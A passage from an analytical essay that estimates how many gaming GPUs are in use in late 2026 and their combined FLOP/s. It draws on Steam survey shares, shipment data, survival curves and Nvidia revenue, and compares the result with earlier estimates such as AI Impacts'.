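| RTX 4060 Laptop | 3.44% | 3,072 | 1.47–2.37 | 11.8 | 23.6 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.28% | 3,072 | 2.46 | 15.1 | 30.2 |
| RTX 5060 | 2.97% | 3,840 | 2.50 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 2.55% | 4,608 | 2.57 | 23.7 | 47.4 |
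| GTX 1650 | 2.37% | 896 | 1.67 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| RX 9070 XT | 1.68% | 4,096 | 2.97 | 48.7 | 195 |
| RTX 2060 Super | 0.71% | 2,176 | 1.65 | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| RTX 3050 | 2%, assumed | 2,560 | 1.78 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 2%, assumed | 4,352 | 2.54 | 22.1 | 44.1 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 2%, assumed | 4,864 | 1.67 | 16.2 | 32.4 |
| RTX 3070 | 2%, assumed | 5,888 | 1.73 | 20.3 | 40.6 |
| RTX 3060 Laptop | 2%, assumed | 3,840 | 1.28–1.70 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
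| RTX 4070 | 2%, assumed | 5,888 | 2.48 | 29.1 | 58.3 |
| All 15 | 36.25% | | | 18.7 | 42.0 |

Each average in the last row is the sum of every card's speed times its share, divided by the total share, 36.25%. Changing all six assumed shares to 1.5% or 2.5% moves the FP32 average by less than 1%, because those cards are about as fast as the rest of the table.

The AMD card matters much more. It makes up less than 5% of the GPUs in the table but supplies over a fifth of the tensor throughput, because AMD doesn't halve the card's speed for 32-bit accumulation. Without this card, the tensor average would be 34.5 TFLOPS instead of 42.0.

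AMD's FP32 figure is also on the high side. It counts four operations per core per cycle instead of two because the newest AMD chips can sometimes carry out two instructions at once, but many programs can't take advantage of this. At two operations per core per cycle, the card would reach 24.3 TFLOPS, and the table's average would fall by 6%.

### The rest of the cards, including "Other"

About 80% of the computers in the survey have a discrete GPU, so the table covers a little less than half of those computers. The remaining 44 percentage points consist of less common models and the discrete GPUs in Valve's "Other" group. Leaving them out would assume that they are as fast, on average, as the cards in the table. They include the fastest cards, which few people can afford, and the oldest ones.

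Current Nvidia and AMD models made up 20.36% of surveyed systems in August 2026, and the four in the table account for about 10.9 points of that. The remaining 9.5 points or so cover other current models, from the RTX 5090 down to the slower laptop chips. An average of 35 TFLOPS seems reasonable for this group, since the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080 reach 44 and 56 but most of the laptop chips fall below 25.

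The other 34 points are older cards. They range from the GTX 1060, at about 4 TFLOPS, to the RTX 4090, at 83. If they are on average as fast as an RTX 3060, the calculation for all discrete GPUs is

| Group | Share of systems | Average FP32, TFLOPS | Average 16-bit tensor, TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 models above | 36.25% | 18.7 | 42 |
| Other current models | 9.5% | 35 | 70 |
| Other older models | 34.25% | 12.7 | 20 |
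| All discrete GPUs | 80% | 18 | 36 |

The tensor average for the older models is less than twice their FP32 average, because many of them have no tensor cores.

The average for the older models is the least certain number here. If it were 8 TFLOPS instead of 12.7, the overall FP32 average would be 16, and if it were 20, the overall average would be 21. With some allowance for error in the other groups, a fair range is 15 to 22 TFLOPS for FP32 and 30 to 44 for tensor throughput. At 36 tensor TFLOPS each, about 27 average gaming GPUs would match the peak tensor throughput of one H100.

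These averages will need updating because the mix of cards keeps changing. TechPowerUp reports that every desktop RTX 50 card among the 15 most common GPUs gained share in November.

### Using the mix of shipments instead

An average based on new cards is much higher. JPR's breakdown of 2022–23 shipments, excluding workstation boards, was 16% entry level, 44% midrange and 40% high end. JPR doesn't say which cards belong in each segment, so the following calculation assigns current models to the segments.

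- Entry level: the RTX 5060, at 19.2 TFLOPS.
- Midrange: the average of the RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 5070, at 27.3 TFLOPS.
- High end: the average of the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080, at 50.1 TFLOPS.

The average new desktop card would then have a speed of

0.16 × 19.2 + 0.44 × 27.3 + 0.40 × 50.1 = 35 TFLOPS,

almost twice the average for the GPUs in use. Some of the gap is due to laptops. If 39 million desktop cards at 35 TFLOPS and 25 million laptop GPUs at an assumed 18 TFLOPS ship in a year, the average new GPU has a speed of 28 TFLOPS. Multiplying the whole installed base by 28 instead of 18 would overstate its capacity by 56%.

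The two averages should be consistent after adjusting for the age of the cards. The RTX 3070 of late 2020 had a peak of 20.3 TFLOPS, and the RTX 5070 of early 2025 has 30.9, an increase of about 10% a year. If card survival follows a Weibull curve with a mean lifetime of five years, the cards in use are 3.2 years old on average. If new cards average 28 TFLOPS and each year's are 10% faster than the last, the cards in use should average roughly 28 ÷ 1.1^3.2, or 21 TFLOPS. That is within the survey's range but near the top, so the speed assumed for new cards may be a little high.

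The result depends on which cards the trend is based on. Nvidia's most expensive models have improved much faster than the popular ones, from 35.6 TFLOPS for the RTX 3090 to 104.8 for the RTX 5090, or about 28% a year. Applying that rate to all cards would put the average for those in use at only 13 TFLOPS. A trend based on flagship cards is therefore a poor guide to the speed of older cohorts.

### Peak and sustained speed

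A card reaches its peak only if every core does a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, which never happens for long in real programs. The clock rate usually isn't the main reason a card falls short. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists a maximum observed clock of 2.91 GHz for the RTX 5090, above the official 2.41 GHz. At 2.91 GHz, its peak would be 127 TFLOPS, but a card doing heavy arithmetic often has to slow down to stay within its power limit.

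Programs also spend time on integer arithmetic, for example to work out where data is stored. In the RTX 50 series, a core can do an FP32 or an integer operation in a given cycle, but not both. If one instruction in four is an integer operation, the FP32 speed can be at most 75% of the peak.

Memory bandwidth is often a much tighter limit. The RTX 5070 can read or write 672 gigabytes a second. To add two long lists of FP32 numbers, the card must read two numbers and write one for each addition, 12 bytes in all. It can therefore do at most 56 billion additions a second, or 0.2% of its peak. Multiplying large matrices comes far closer to the peak because the chip can reuse each number many times after reading it.

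The same limit applies when someone runs a language model at home. Suppose the model has 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 8 gigabytes. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), the card must read all 8 gigabytes and do about two operations per parameter. The RTX 5070 can therefore produce at most 84 tokens a second for one user, which takes 0.67 TFLOPS, about 1% of its tensor throughput. Handling many requests at once would use much more of that throughput, because the card could read each parameter once and apply it to all of them.

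Published timings show that a card may deliver much less than its headline speed in practice. According to Nvidia's architecture paper, an RTX 4090 takes 15 seconds to generate an image with FLUX.dev using 16-bit numbers, while an RTX 5090 takes just over 5 seconds using 4-bit numbers. The RTX 5090 is therefore about three times as fast, but its dense 4-bit peak is ten times the RTX 4090's 16-bit peak with a 32-bit accumulator, and five times its peak with a 16-bit accumulator. The RTX 5090 thus achieved only 30 to 60% as much of its peak as the RTX 4090 did. The timings are Nvidia's own, and the company had a strong incentive to choose a favourable example.

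The fraction of peak speed a GPU sustains depends heavily on the task, so it is better to estimate the installed base at peak speed and apply a separate factor for sustained use. For training and other work dominated by large matrix multiplications, 30 to 50% is a reasonable assumption, similar to what well-run training on datacenter chips achieves. At 40%, the average gaming GPU would sustain about 14 TFLOPS of tensor throughput. For single-user text generation, the factor is closer to 1%.

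Any comparison between gaming cards and datacenter chips has to measure both in the same way. Comparing the sustained speed of one with the peak speed of the other would change the ratio by a factor of two or three, even for well-optimised training.

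## A worked estimate for late 2026

About 260 million gaming GPUs should be in use at the end of 2026, with a combined peak speed of about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP32 and twice that in 16-bit tensor throughput. These totals come from counting the GPUs in two ways, from shipments and from Steam's users, and then multiplying by their average speed, as shown in the numbered steps below. They cover only discrete GPUs in consumers' desktops and laptops.

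### Route one: shipments and survival

The example in each step uses the GPUs shipped in 2022 and a mean lifetime of six years.

1. Take the year's desktop card shipments and subtract 13% for workstation boards and cards in servers. This reduces 37.9 million cards to 33.0 million.
2. Add 25 million laptop GPUs, which gives 58.0 million. (For 2026, add only three-quarters of that number, because the latest card shipments run to September.)
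3. Find the average age of the GPUs at the end of 2026. If they reach users one quarter after they ship, those from 2022 came into use around the start of October that year, so they are 4.25 years old. Those from 2026 are about 0.4 years old.
4. Calculate the fraction still in use from the Weibull curve with k = 2. The scale λ is 6 ÷ 0.886, or 6.77 years, so the fraction is exp(−(4.25 ÷ 6.77)²) = 0.674.
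5. Multiply to get the survivors, 58.0 × 0.674 = 39 million, and add up all the years.

The table gives the results in millions for three mean lifetimes. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Year shipped | Consumer GPUs shipped | In use, 4-year mean | In use, 6-year mean | In use, 8-year mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, three quarters | 49.6 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| 2025 | 64.0 | 59 | 62 | 63 |
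| 2024 | 55.2 | 43 | 49 | 52 |
| 2023 | 52.0 | 31 | 41 | 46 |
| 2022 | 58.0 | 24 | 39 | 46 |
| 2021 | 67.8 | 18 | 37 | 48 |
| 2020 | 61.5 | 9 | 26 | 38 |
| 2019 | 58.9 | 4 | 19 | 31 |
| 2018 | 64.2 | 2 | 15 | 28 |
| 2017 | 64.2 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| Before 2017 | 64.2 a year | 1 | 16 | 65 |
| Total | | 241 | 364 | 489 |

The rows for 2018 and earlier use the placeholder of 45 million desktop cards a year. Those assumed shipments hardly affect the estimate with a four-year lifetime, but they account for almost a quarter of the GPUs in use with an eight-year lifetime.

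A mean lifetime of five years, the starting point suggested by the evidence, gives 302 million GPUs in use, about 177 million in desktops and 125 million in laptops.

### Route two: Steam's users

6. Multiply Steam's monthly active accounts by the number of computers per account, the share of computers with a discrete GPU, and the allowance for computers that don't run Steam:

198 million × 1.1 × 0.80 × 1.25 = 218 million.

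Without the last factor, the result is 174 million discrete GPUs in computers that run Steam in a given month.

### Why the two counts differ

Route one with a five-year lifetime gives 302 million GPUs, 39% more than route two's 218 million. Route one would match route two if the mean lifetime were about 3.6 years. For route two to match route one, the allowance for computers without Steam would have to be 1.73 instead of 1.25. That would mean 42% of consumers' discrete GPUs are in computers that don't run Steam in a typical month, though some of those would belong to Steam users who didn't open it that month.

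The share of recent cards on Steam puts an upper limit on the number of gaming GPUs in use. Current Nvidia and AMD models are in 20.36% of surveyed computers, or about 25% of those with a discrete GPU. Suppliers had shipped roughly 85 million consumer GPUs since those models became widely available. Even if all of these were current models, the total in use would be at most about 334 million.

This limit makes an eight-year mean lifetime very unlikely, and it also makes six years less likely. The limit would be too low if Steam users have newer cards than other people, which they may well do. But some of the 85 million GPUs shipped were certainly older models, which lowers the total. For 302 million GPUs to be in use, 90% of those shipments would have to be current models, compared with 65% for 218 million. 90% seems high, because shops and laptop makers were still selling plenty of older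 models in 2025.

Laptops probably explain much of the gap. *Jon Peddie Research's annual GPU Market and Products report* put 2024 shipments of PC GPUs at more than 251 million, about 24% more than shipments of processors. That implies 202 million processors and a surplus of 49 million GPUs. Subtracting the 34.7 million desktop cards leaves 14 million laptop GPUs for the year, well below the assumed 25 million, though as before, the surplus gives only a minimum. If 14 million were the true number every year, route one would give 247 million GPUs.

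Laptops also seem underrepresented on Steam. They contain 41% of the GPUs in route one, but the two laptop models among the 15 common GPUs listed earlier make up only 15% of that group's combined share. Counting less common laptop chips would narrow the gap, and the survey doesn't always separate older laptop chips from desktop cards of the same name. Still, many people probably use a laptop with a discrete GPU for study or design work and never install Steam.

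Jon Peddie Research's *The Balance of Power in Gaming Report 2018* (2018), which AMD commissioned, provides some older support for this. It estimated that 73.8% of graphics cards ended up in gaming PCs and remarked that "not many notebooks" were used for gaming. Applying the 73.8% to all desktop cards in use, including workstation boards, gives 150 million in gaming PCs. If all of those computers run Steam, at most 24 million of route two's 174 million are laptops. That would be a fifth of the laptops in route one, which is probably too few, and the 73.8% may be out of date.

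7. Take 260 million, halfway between the two counts, as the central estimate.

A reasonable range is 180 to 340 million gaming GPUs in use. For the total to be as low as 180 million, the mean lifetime would have to be under four years, even with the minimum number of laptops. The high end is just above the limit implied by the share of current models on Steam.

### From the count to FLOP/s

8. Multiply the count by the average speed of the GPUs in use, 18 TFLOPS in FP32 and 36 TFLOPS in dense 16-bit tensor throughput. The central totals are

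260 million × 18 trillion = 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP32, and

260 million × 36 trillion = 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in tensor throughput.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use, millions | 180 | 260 | 340 |
| Average FP32 speed, TFLOPS | 15 | 18 | 22 |
| Average tensor speed, TFLOPS | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Total FP32, 10²¹ FLOP/s | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Total tensor throughput, 10²¹ FLOP/s | 6.1 | 9.4 | 12.9 |

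The low and high totals are a little closer to the central total than the products of the counts and speeds above them, because the count and the speed are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. The low count is 31% below the central count, and the low speed is 17% below the central speed. If the errors are independent, the combined error is √(31² + 17²), or about 35%, which gives a low total of 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP32. Multiplying the two low values would give 2.7 × 10²¹, and multiplying the two high values would give 7.5 × 10²¹.

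The errors aren't fully independent. If the count is higher because people keep their cards longer, the extra cards are old and slow, which lowers the average speed. This makes the extremes even less likely.

The tensor total equals the peak throughput of about 9.5 million H100s, using the H100's dense 16-bit speed of about 989 TFLOPS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the chip at 1,979 TFLOPS, which is its 8-bit speed. Dividing the 16-bit total by that figure would give half as many H100s.

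These are all peak speeds. If all the GPUs ran at once at 40% of peak, the share assumed for well-optimised training, they would sustain about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

### Why lifetimes matter less for capacity

Estimating how capacity changes with GPU lifetime requires a separate speed for each cohort in route one, rather than one average speed for all GPUs.

The calculation starts from the earlier estimate of 28 TFLOPS for the average new GPU and assumes that this average has grown 15% a year. The 2025 cohort therefore averages 28 ÷ 1.15 = 24.3 TFLOPS, the 2024 cohort 21.2, and so on. The 15% rate lies between the yearly gain of about 10% from the RTX 3070 to the RTX 5070 and the yearly gain of about 19% from the GTX 1060 (2016, about 4 TFLOPS) to the RTX 5060 (2025, 19.2 TFLOPS).

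| Mean lifetime, years | GPUs in use, millions | Average FP32 speed, TFLOPS | FP32 capacity, 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 241 | 21.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 302 | 19.7 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 364 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 489 | 16.0 | 7.8 |

Doubling the lifetime from four to eight years doubles the count but raises the capacity by only 53%, because the 248 million extra GPUs average 11 TFLOPS, about half the speed of those already counted. With an eight-year lifetime, the 65 million GPUs from before 2017 are 13% of the count and 4% of the capacity, so the estimate depends little on their assumed shipments.

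The oldest cards add almost nothing to the total. According to *High Performance Computing and Computational Intelligence Applications with MultiChaos Perspective* (2022), Nvidia's top card of 2006, the 8800 GTX, reached 0.35 TFLOPS, so it would take 52 of them to match one average GPU today.

Two cards in the Steam survey show the same effect. Abraham, in *What's going on with Nvidia GPUs and PC gaming power consumption*, found the old GTX 1050 on 1.14% of users' computers and the RTX 4090 on 1.18%. A GTX 1050 runs at 1.9 TFLOPS and an RTX 4090 at 83, so the RTX 4090s supply about 45 times as much capacity in total. The estimate of total capacity would fall by several percent without the RTX 4090s but barely change without the GTX 1050s.

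Old chips supply an even smaller share of computing power in datacenters than in gaming. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. At that rate, chips installed at least four years ago make up less than 4% (1/2.3⁴) of today's total. By comparison, gaming GPUs shipped before 2023 still supply 23% of gaming capacity in route one with a five-year lifetime.

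Peddie asks how often gamers will replace their cards now that prices are higher. If they wait longer, the number of cards in use could stay about the same for several years even as shipments fall. Total computing capacity would grow more slowly, because gamers would be keeping their cards instead of replacing them with faster ones.

### Which inputs move the result most

In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their central values. Route one uses a five-year lifetime and a separate speed for each cohort, while route two uses the survey average of 18 TFLOPS.

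| Input | Range tried | GPUs in use, millions | FP32 capacity, 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route one, central** | | 302 | 5.9 |
| Mean lifetime | 4–7 years | 241–426 | 5.1–7.3 |
| Laptop GPUs shipped a year | 20–30 million | 277–327 | 5.6–6.2 |
| Share of desktop cards counted | 74–90% | 275–308 | 5.3–6.1 |
| Average speed of new GPUs | 24–32 TFLOPS | 302 | 5.1–6.8 |
| Yearly gain in speed | 20–10% | 302 | 5.4–6.6 |
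| **Route two, central** | | 218 | 3.9 |
| Monthly active accounts | 160–240 million | 176–264 | 3.2–4.8 |
| Computers per account | 0.9–1.3 | 178–257 | 3.2–4.6 |
| Share with a discrete GPU | 75–85% | 204–231 | 3.7–4.2 |
| Allowance for computers without Steam | 1.10–1.40 | 192–244 | 3.4–4.4 |
| Average speed in use | 15–22 TFLOPS | 218 | 3.3–4.8 |

The mean lifetime matters most in route one. Extending it from five years to seven raises the count by 41% and the capacity by 23%. The estimated speed of new GPUs affects capacity almost as much, and it depends on a rough match between current models and JPR's old price segments. Someone with a few hours to improve the estimate should start with a better breakdown of recent shipments by model.

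In route two, the number of accounts, the number of computers per account and the average speed affect the capacity estimate by similar amounts. The share with a discrete GPU has little effect, since an error of five percentage points would change the count by only 6%.

The range for laptops also has a modest effect on capacity. Laptop GPUs make up 41% of route one's count but only about a quarter of its capacity, because they are slower. If the two routes differed only in their laptop counts, their capacities would differ by less than their total counts do.

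### The AI Impacts estimate of 2023

The new central total for gaming GPUs alone is 19% higher than the 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP32 that AI Impacts estimated for all GPUs in early 2023.

That calculation started from yearly spending on GPUs. The market figures covered only 2017 to 2022, so AI Impacts fitted two straight lines, one rising slowly before 2017 and the other steeply afterwards. It took FLOP/s per dollar from a trend that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found in a dataset of GPUs, and assumed that GPU lifetimes were normally distributed with a mean of six years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. AI Impacts estimated Google's own AI chips separately, and they added less than 1% to the total.

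Repeating route one for the end of 2022, with a five-year lifetime and the same speed trend, shows how much of the difference is growth. It gives about 315 million GPUs with a capacity of 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, compared with 302 million and 5.9 × 10²¹ at the end of 2026. Capacity therefore grew by about 68% in four years, entirely because the GPUs became faster. (The small fall in the count may not be real, since it depends on the assumed shipments for 2017 and 2018.)

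If the central total of 4.7 × 10²¹ grew at the same rate, it was about 2.8 × 10²¹ at the end of 2022. The AI Impacts figure is 41% higher. The central total exceeds the AI Impacts figure because of growth, and differences in scope and method offset part of that growth.

Datacenter chips explain little of the 41% because the comparison is in FP32. The main datacenter chip at the time, Nvidia's A100, runs at 19.5 TFLOPS in FP32, similar to a good gaming card. Two million of them would have added only 0.04 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Integrated GPUs are a more likely explanation, since at least one of the market reports counted revenue from them, including those in Apple's devices. For example, 1.5 billion integrated GPUs at 0.75 TFLOPS each would supply 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about the whole difference.

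The AI Impacts method could easily be off by that much in either direction, so this doesn't confirm the estimate. Because of the paywalls, outsiders can't check whether the market figures record chip designers' revenue or what buyers paid for finished cards. If they record designers' revenue but the FLOP/s per dollar come from card prices, the method's result is too low. Counting integrated GPUs as if they delivered as much speed per dollar as graphics cards makes it too high.

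The lifetimes are guesses too. AI Impacts based its mean of six years on anecdotal claims that GPUs last five years with heavy use and seven or more with moderate use, but people may not use a GPU for as long as it works. The shape of the curve matters less. Using the same normal distribution in route one gives 361 million GPUs and 7.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, within about 5% of the Weibull results for a six-year mean.

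As a sanity check, AI Impacts also compared its estimate with the training of Google's language model PaLM, which took 64 days and would have used about 0.01% of the estimated total. AI Impacts found that share plausible. But if the total had been ten times larger or smaller, the share would have been 0.001% or 0.1%, and either would have seemed just as plausible.

### A forum estimate that mistook a quarter for a year

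An answer on an online forum, apparently from 2021, reached a much lower total. It assumed that Nvidia and AMD shipped 12 million graphics cards a year for five years and that a typical card ran at 20 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic:

12 million × 5 × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The answer left out laptops and was meant to include datacenter cards. Its main mistake was almost certainly treating one quarter's shipments, 12 million cards, as a full year's. Suppliers shipped 42 million desktop cards in 2020, and using that number would raise the total to 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

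The other assumptions are rough but partly cancel out. The answer used the RTX 2080 as its typical card, a high-end model much faster than most cards in use, but left out that card's tensor cores. It also assumed that nobody retired a card within five years and that older cards added almost nothing.

The new tensor total is 7.8 times the forum's total. Correcting the forum's shipment figure, which confused a quarter with a year, accounts for a factor of 3.5 and leaves 2.2 for everything else. If GPU speed grew 15% a year for six years, it would increase by a factor of 2.3, so faster GPUs could explain nearly all of the rest, although the agreement is partly luck.

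### Other totals, and the lack of newer ones

*The Balance of Power in Gaming Report 2018* contains two tables of the "installed base" of gaming GPUs. For 2017, one gives 50 million and the other 489 million. In every year from 2012 to 2017, the second table's total rises by exactly the first table's figure for that year, which was 50.23 million in 2017. The first table therefore shows yearly additions, and the second is a running total that doesn't subtract GPUs no longer in use.

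Neither number is the installed base. Applying a five-year mean lifetime to the yearly additions gives about 230 million GPUs in use at the end of 2017, or 170 million without Intel's integrated graphics. Jon Peddie Research also wrote that it considered gaming cards "acquired over the past three years" when counting equipment in use. For the end of 2026, a three-year cut-off would give 115 million desktop cards before any deduction for other uses, compared with 203 million from a five-year Weibull curve.

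Grace (2016) estimated that all the world's computing hardware supplied 0.2 to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Gaming GPUs alone now supply three times the top of that range. If their capacity grew by 15 to 20% a year, they already supplied roughly 0.7 to 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2016, so the low end of the range was probably too low. Grace had noticed a similar problem, because the estimate implied that computing capacity grew much more slowly after 2007 than before.

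No newer total for gaming GPUs seems to exist. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* excludes consumer devices because they would be too hard to put to other uses. DeLong (2026) guessed in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* that all the world's computing comes to 10¹⁰ TOPS, or 10²² operations a second. That is barely more than the tensor throughput of gaming GPUs alone, so the guess is almost certainly too low.

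Abraham used the Steam survey to estimate energy use instead of FLOP/s. The article says an RTX 4090 uses 804.8 kilowatt-hours a year if it runs for an hour a day at 70% of full power. At 450 watts, the card would use only 115 kilowatt-hours. The published figure is seven times higher and would be right for seven hours a day, so using it to estimate the number of cards would give the wrong answer.

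Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers how much spare computing capacity could help train AI models, but its total covers only AI chips. It also gives a record for volunteer computing of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, set by Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers for protein simulations. That is about 0.05% of the FP32 capacity of today's gaming GPUs, and some of the Folding@home total came from other hardware.

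## Checking the estimate against vendor claims, revenue and mining

The central estimate of 260 million gaming GPUs relies on JPR's shipment figures and the Steam survey. Nvidia's statements about its customers imply a similar total, roughly 240 to 270 million. Its gaming revenue is consistent with the number of GPUs shipped but can't be used to determine how many went into laptops. Mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which once used millions of GPUs, gives only a low minimum.

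### What Nvidia means by 200 million gamers

Nvidia has used almost the same number for its gaming customers since 2018.

| Date | Claim | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 200 million gamers | People |
| August 2020 | More than 200 million gamers | People |
| November 2023 | More than 200 million gamers | People |
| January 2024 | Over 100 million RTX PCs and workstations | Computers |
| January 2024 | 100 million RTX GPUs | GPUs |
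| 2025 | More than 200 million gamers and creators | People |

The first figure comes from an Nvidia brochure, and Nvidia (2021) repeated it as "more than 200 million" in its annual review. A footnote in Nvidia's *Q4 FY2022 Investor Presentation* (2022) dates the number to August 2020, so it was 18 months old when Nvidia presented it to investors. The footnote defines gamers as consumers who buy Nvidia's GPUs to play video games. Another slide calls them PC gamers, so the number probably leaves out owners of the Nintendo Switch, a console with an Nvidia chip.

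Nvidia (2025) widened the group to "gamers and creators" without raising the number. The company may simply have stopped updating it.

A flat number is plausible, since the shipment method gives about 315 million GPUs in use at the end of 2022 and 302 million at the end of 2026. But "more than 200 million" could mean 201 million or 299 million, so we can infer little about growth from it. The number of GPUs could also be below 200 million, because the figure is for gamers, some of whom share computers. If four people use every three gaming PCs, 200 million gamers need only 150 million GPUs.

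### The share of Nvidia's cards that are RTX

Nvidia's statements about RTX cards are more useful. These are the models with tensor cores and ray-tracing units that it has sold since 2018. In November 2023, Nvidia's *Investor Presentation Q3 FY24* (2023) put them at 47% of the installed base of GeForce, its gaming brand. Two months later the company announced an installed base of 100 million RTX GPUs. Together these imply

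100 million ÷ 0.47 = 213 million GeForce GPUs in use.

Other makers' cards have to be added to Nvidia's 213 million. Nvidia shipped about 80% of desktop cards in 2022, and it has nearly 90% of the discrete GPUs on Steam if half of AMD's GPUs there are discrete. If Nvidia's share was 80 to 90%, the total for all makers was 237 to 266 million. The estimate from shipments is 303 million for the end of 2023, which is probably too high because it would put Nvidia's share at only 70%.

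Nvidia also described the 100 million as "RTX AI PCs and workstations". If 8 million were workstations, the total for all makers would drop to between 217 and 245 million, though that version of the claim was "over 100 million", which would raise the total. Nvidia labels its percentages as its own estimates and doesn't explain the method. It may have calculated one of the two numbers from the other, and dividing them would then only recover the total it started with. Even so, that total would be Nvidia's internal estimate, and the company has sales and software data that outsiders lack.

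The 2023 presentation also mentions "several hundred million GPUs" that can run CUDA. That number is too vague to use, and it must include GPUs outside gaming.

The growth of the RTX share can be used to check recent shipments. In early 2021, fewer than 15% of GeForce users had RTX cards. AllMind's *Q1 2023 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*, a machine transcript of a call in spring 2022, puts the share at almost a third. If the GeForce base stayed near 213 million, the number of RTX cards in use rose from at most 32 million in early 2021 to 100 million in late 2023, a net gain of at least 68 million.

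The shipment route gives about 163 million consumer GPUs shipped over that period. Assuming an 80% share, Nvidia shipped about 130 million of them, so the increase in RTX cards in use equals only about half of its shipments. Many of the other GPUs were cheaper models without RTX, some were in mining farms, and a few were RTX cards that had already gone out of use. Half still seems low, and the fraction would rise to nearly two-thirds if laptop GPU shipments were 14 million a year instead of 25 million.

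Nvidia's presentation can also test the average speed. It put only 20% of the installed base at or above the performance of an RTX 3060, whose FP32 speed is 12.7 TFLOPS. If the slower 80% averaged 7 TFLOPS and the faster 20% averaged 22, the overall average was

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 22 = 10 TFLOPS.

The speeds assumed for each cohort in the shipment route give an average of 12.7 TFLOPS for the end of 2023. The two averages in the calculation are guesses, but the top fifth would have to average about 35 TFLOPS, more than an RTX 3080, to reach 12.7, so the cohort speeds look too high for 2023. This is a reason to prefer the lower average from the Steam survey, as the central estimate does, and to take the lower half of that estimate's capacity range seriously.

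Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia* reports that Nvidia showed a chart at the launch of the RTX 5050 with more than 50 million gamers using cheaper cards from three older generations, such as the GTX 1650 and RTX 3060. Six such models in the earlier table of common cards make up about 12.7% of computers on Steam, or 34 million after the allowances for extra computers and for those without Steam. Other popular older cards, such as the GTX 1060 and RTX 2060, could easily account for the remaining 16 million.

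### Revenue per chip

Nvidia's gaming revenue gives another check on shipments. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 revenue corresponds roughly to shipments in calendar 2025. Nvidia (2023) reported gaming revenue of $9.07 billion for fiscal 2023. For fiscal 2026, it reported $16.0 billion, up 41% from the previous year, which implies about $11.4 billion for fiscal 2025.

Dividing revenue by the number of GPUs shows whether the price per unit is believable. The table starts from JPR's desktop shipments and removes a tenth for workstation boards, which Nvidia reported separately. It keeps gaming cards that ended up in servers, because Nvidia would normally have recorded them as gaming sales. It then multiplies the remaining shipments by Nvidia's approximate market share (80%, 87% and 92%) and adds an assumed 22 million laptop GPUs a year. From revenue, it subtracts an assumed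 $1 billion a year for console chips (20 million chips at $50 each).

| Calendar year | Gaming revenue, $ billion | Without consoles, $ billion | Nvidia GPUs, millions | Revenue per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 49 | $164 |
| 2024 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 49 | $210 |
| 2025 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 59 | $254 |

These amounts are far below shop prices because Nvidia mostly sells chips to other companies, which build the cards. The price of a finished card also covers the circuit board, the cooler, assembly, shipping and the margins of the card maker and the shop. For the same mix of new models as in the speed calculation, the average launch price of a desktop card in 2025 was about $613. Dividing $16.0 billion by that price gives 26 million GPUs, fewer than the 37 million that Nvidia shipped for desktops alone.

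If Nvidia receives half the launch price, its desktop GPUs brought in $11.4 billion in 2025. That leaves $3.6 billion for laptop GPUs, or $165 each if there were 22 million and $260 each if there were only 14 million. Both prices are possible, so we can't determine the number of laptop GPUs from revenue. The price per laptop GPU depends even more on the share of the launch price that Nvidia receives. With 22 million laptop GPUs, it would be about $270 at a 40% share and only about $60 at a 60% share.

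The trend is easier to judge than the level. In the table, revenue per GPU rises by about 16% a year from 2022 to 2025. Nvidia reported 10% a year for the three years to fiscal 2023, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA* (2022) reports 13% a year over the previous five years. At those rates, the 2025 revenue would correspond to 63 to 69 million GPUs instead of 59 million. But Nvidia's prices may well have risen faster with its newest cards, and the gap is small given how many inputs are assumptions. So there is no sign in the revenue that JPR has greatly overcounted desktop cards.

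### What revenue reveals about older shipments

Nvidia's growth figures suggest that laptop shipments were much lower before the pandemic. According to the 2023 presentation, unit sales grew by 9% a year from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2023, or 30% in total. With prices rising by 10% a year, this implies revenue growth of 20% a year, close to the 18% that Nvidia reported for all gaming.

Desktop cards can't explain the growth in units, because Nvidia shipped 28 to 30 million of them in 2019 and 30.3 million in 2022. Adding 22 million laptop GPUs brings the 2022 total to 52.3 million. Dividing that by 1.3, the growth in units since 2019, gives a 2019 total of about 40 million. Of those, 10 to 12 million would have been in laptops, about half the number in 2022.

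The shipment route assumed the same 25 million laptop GPUs in every year. Lowering that by 10 to 12 million for 2019 and earlier would remove about 5 million GPUs from the total at the end of 2026 with a five-year lifetime. (The effect on earlier years would be much larger, so the small fall in the installed base since 2022 may actually have been a rise.)

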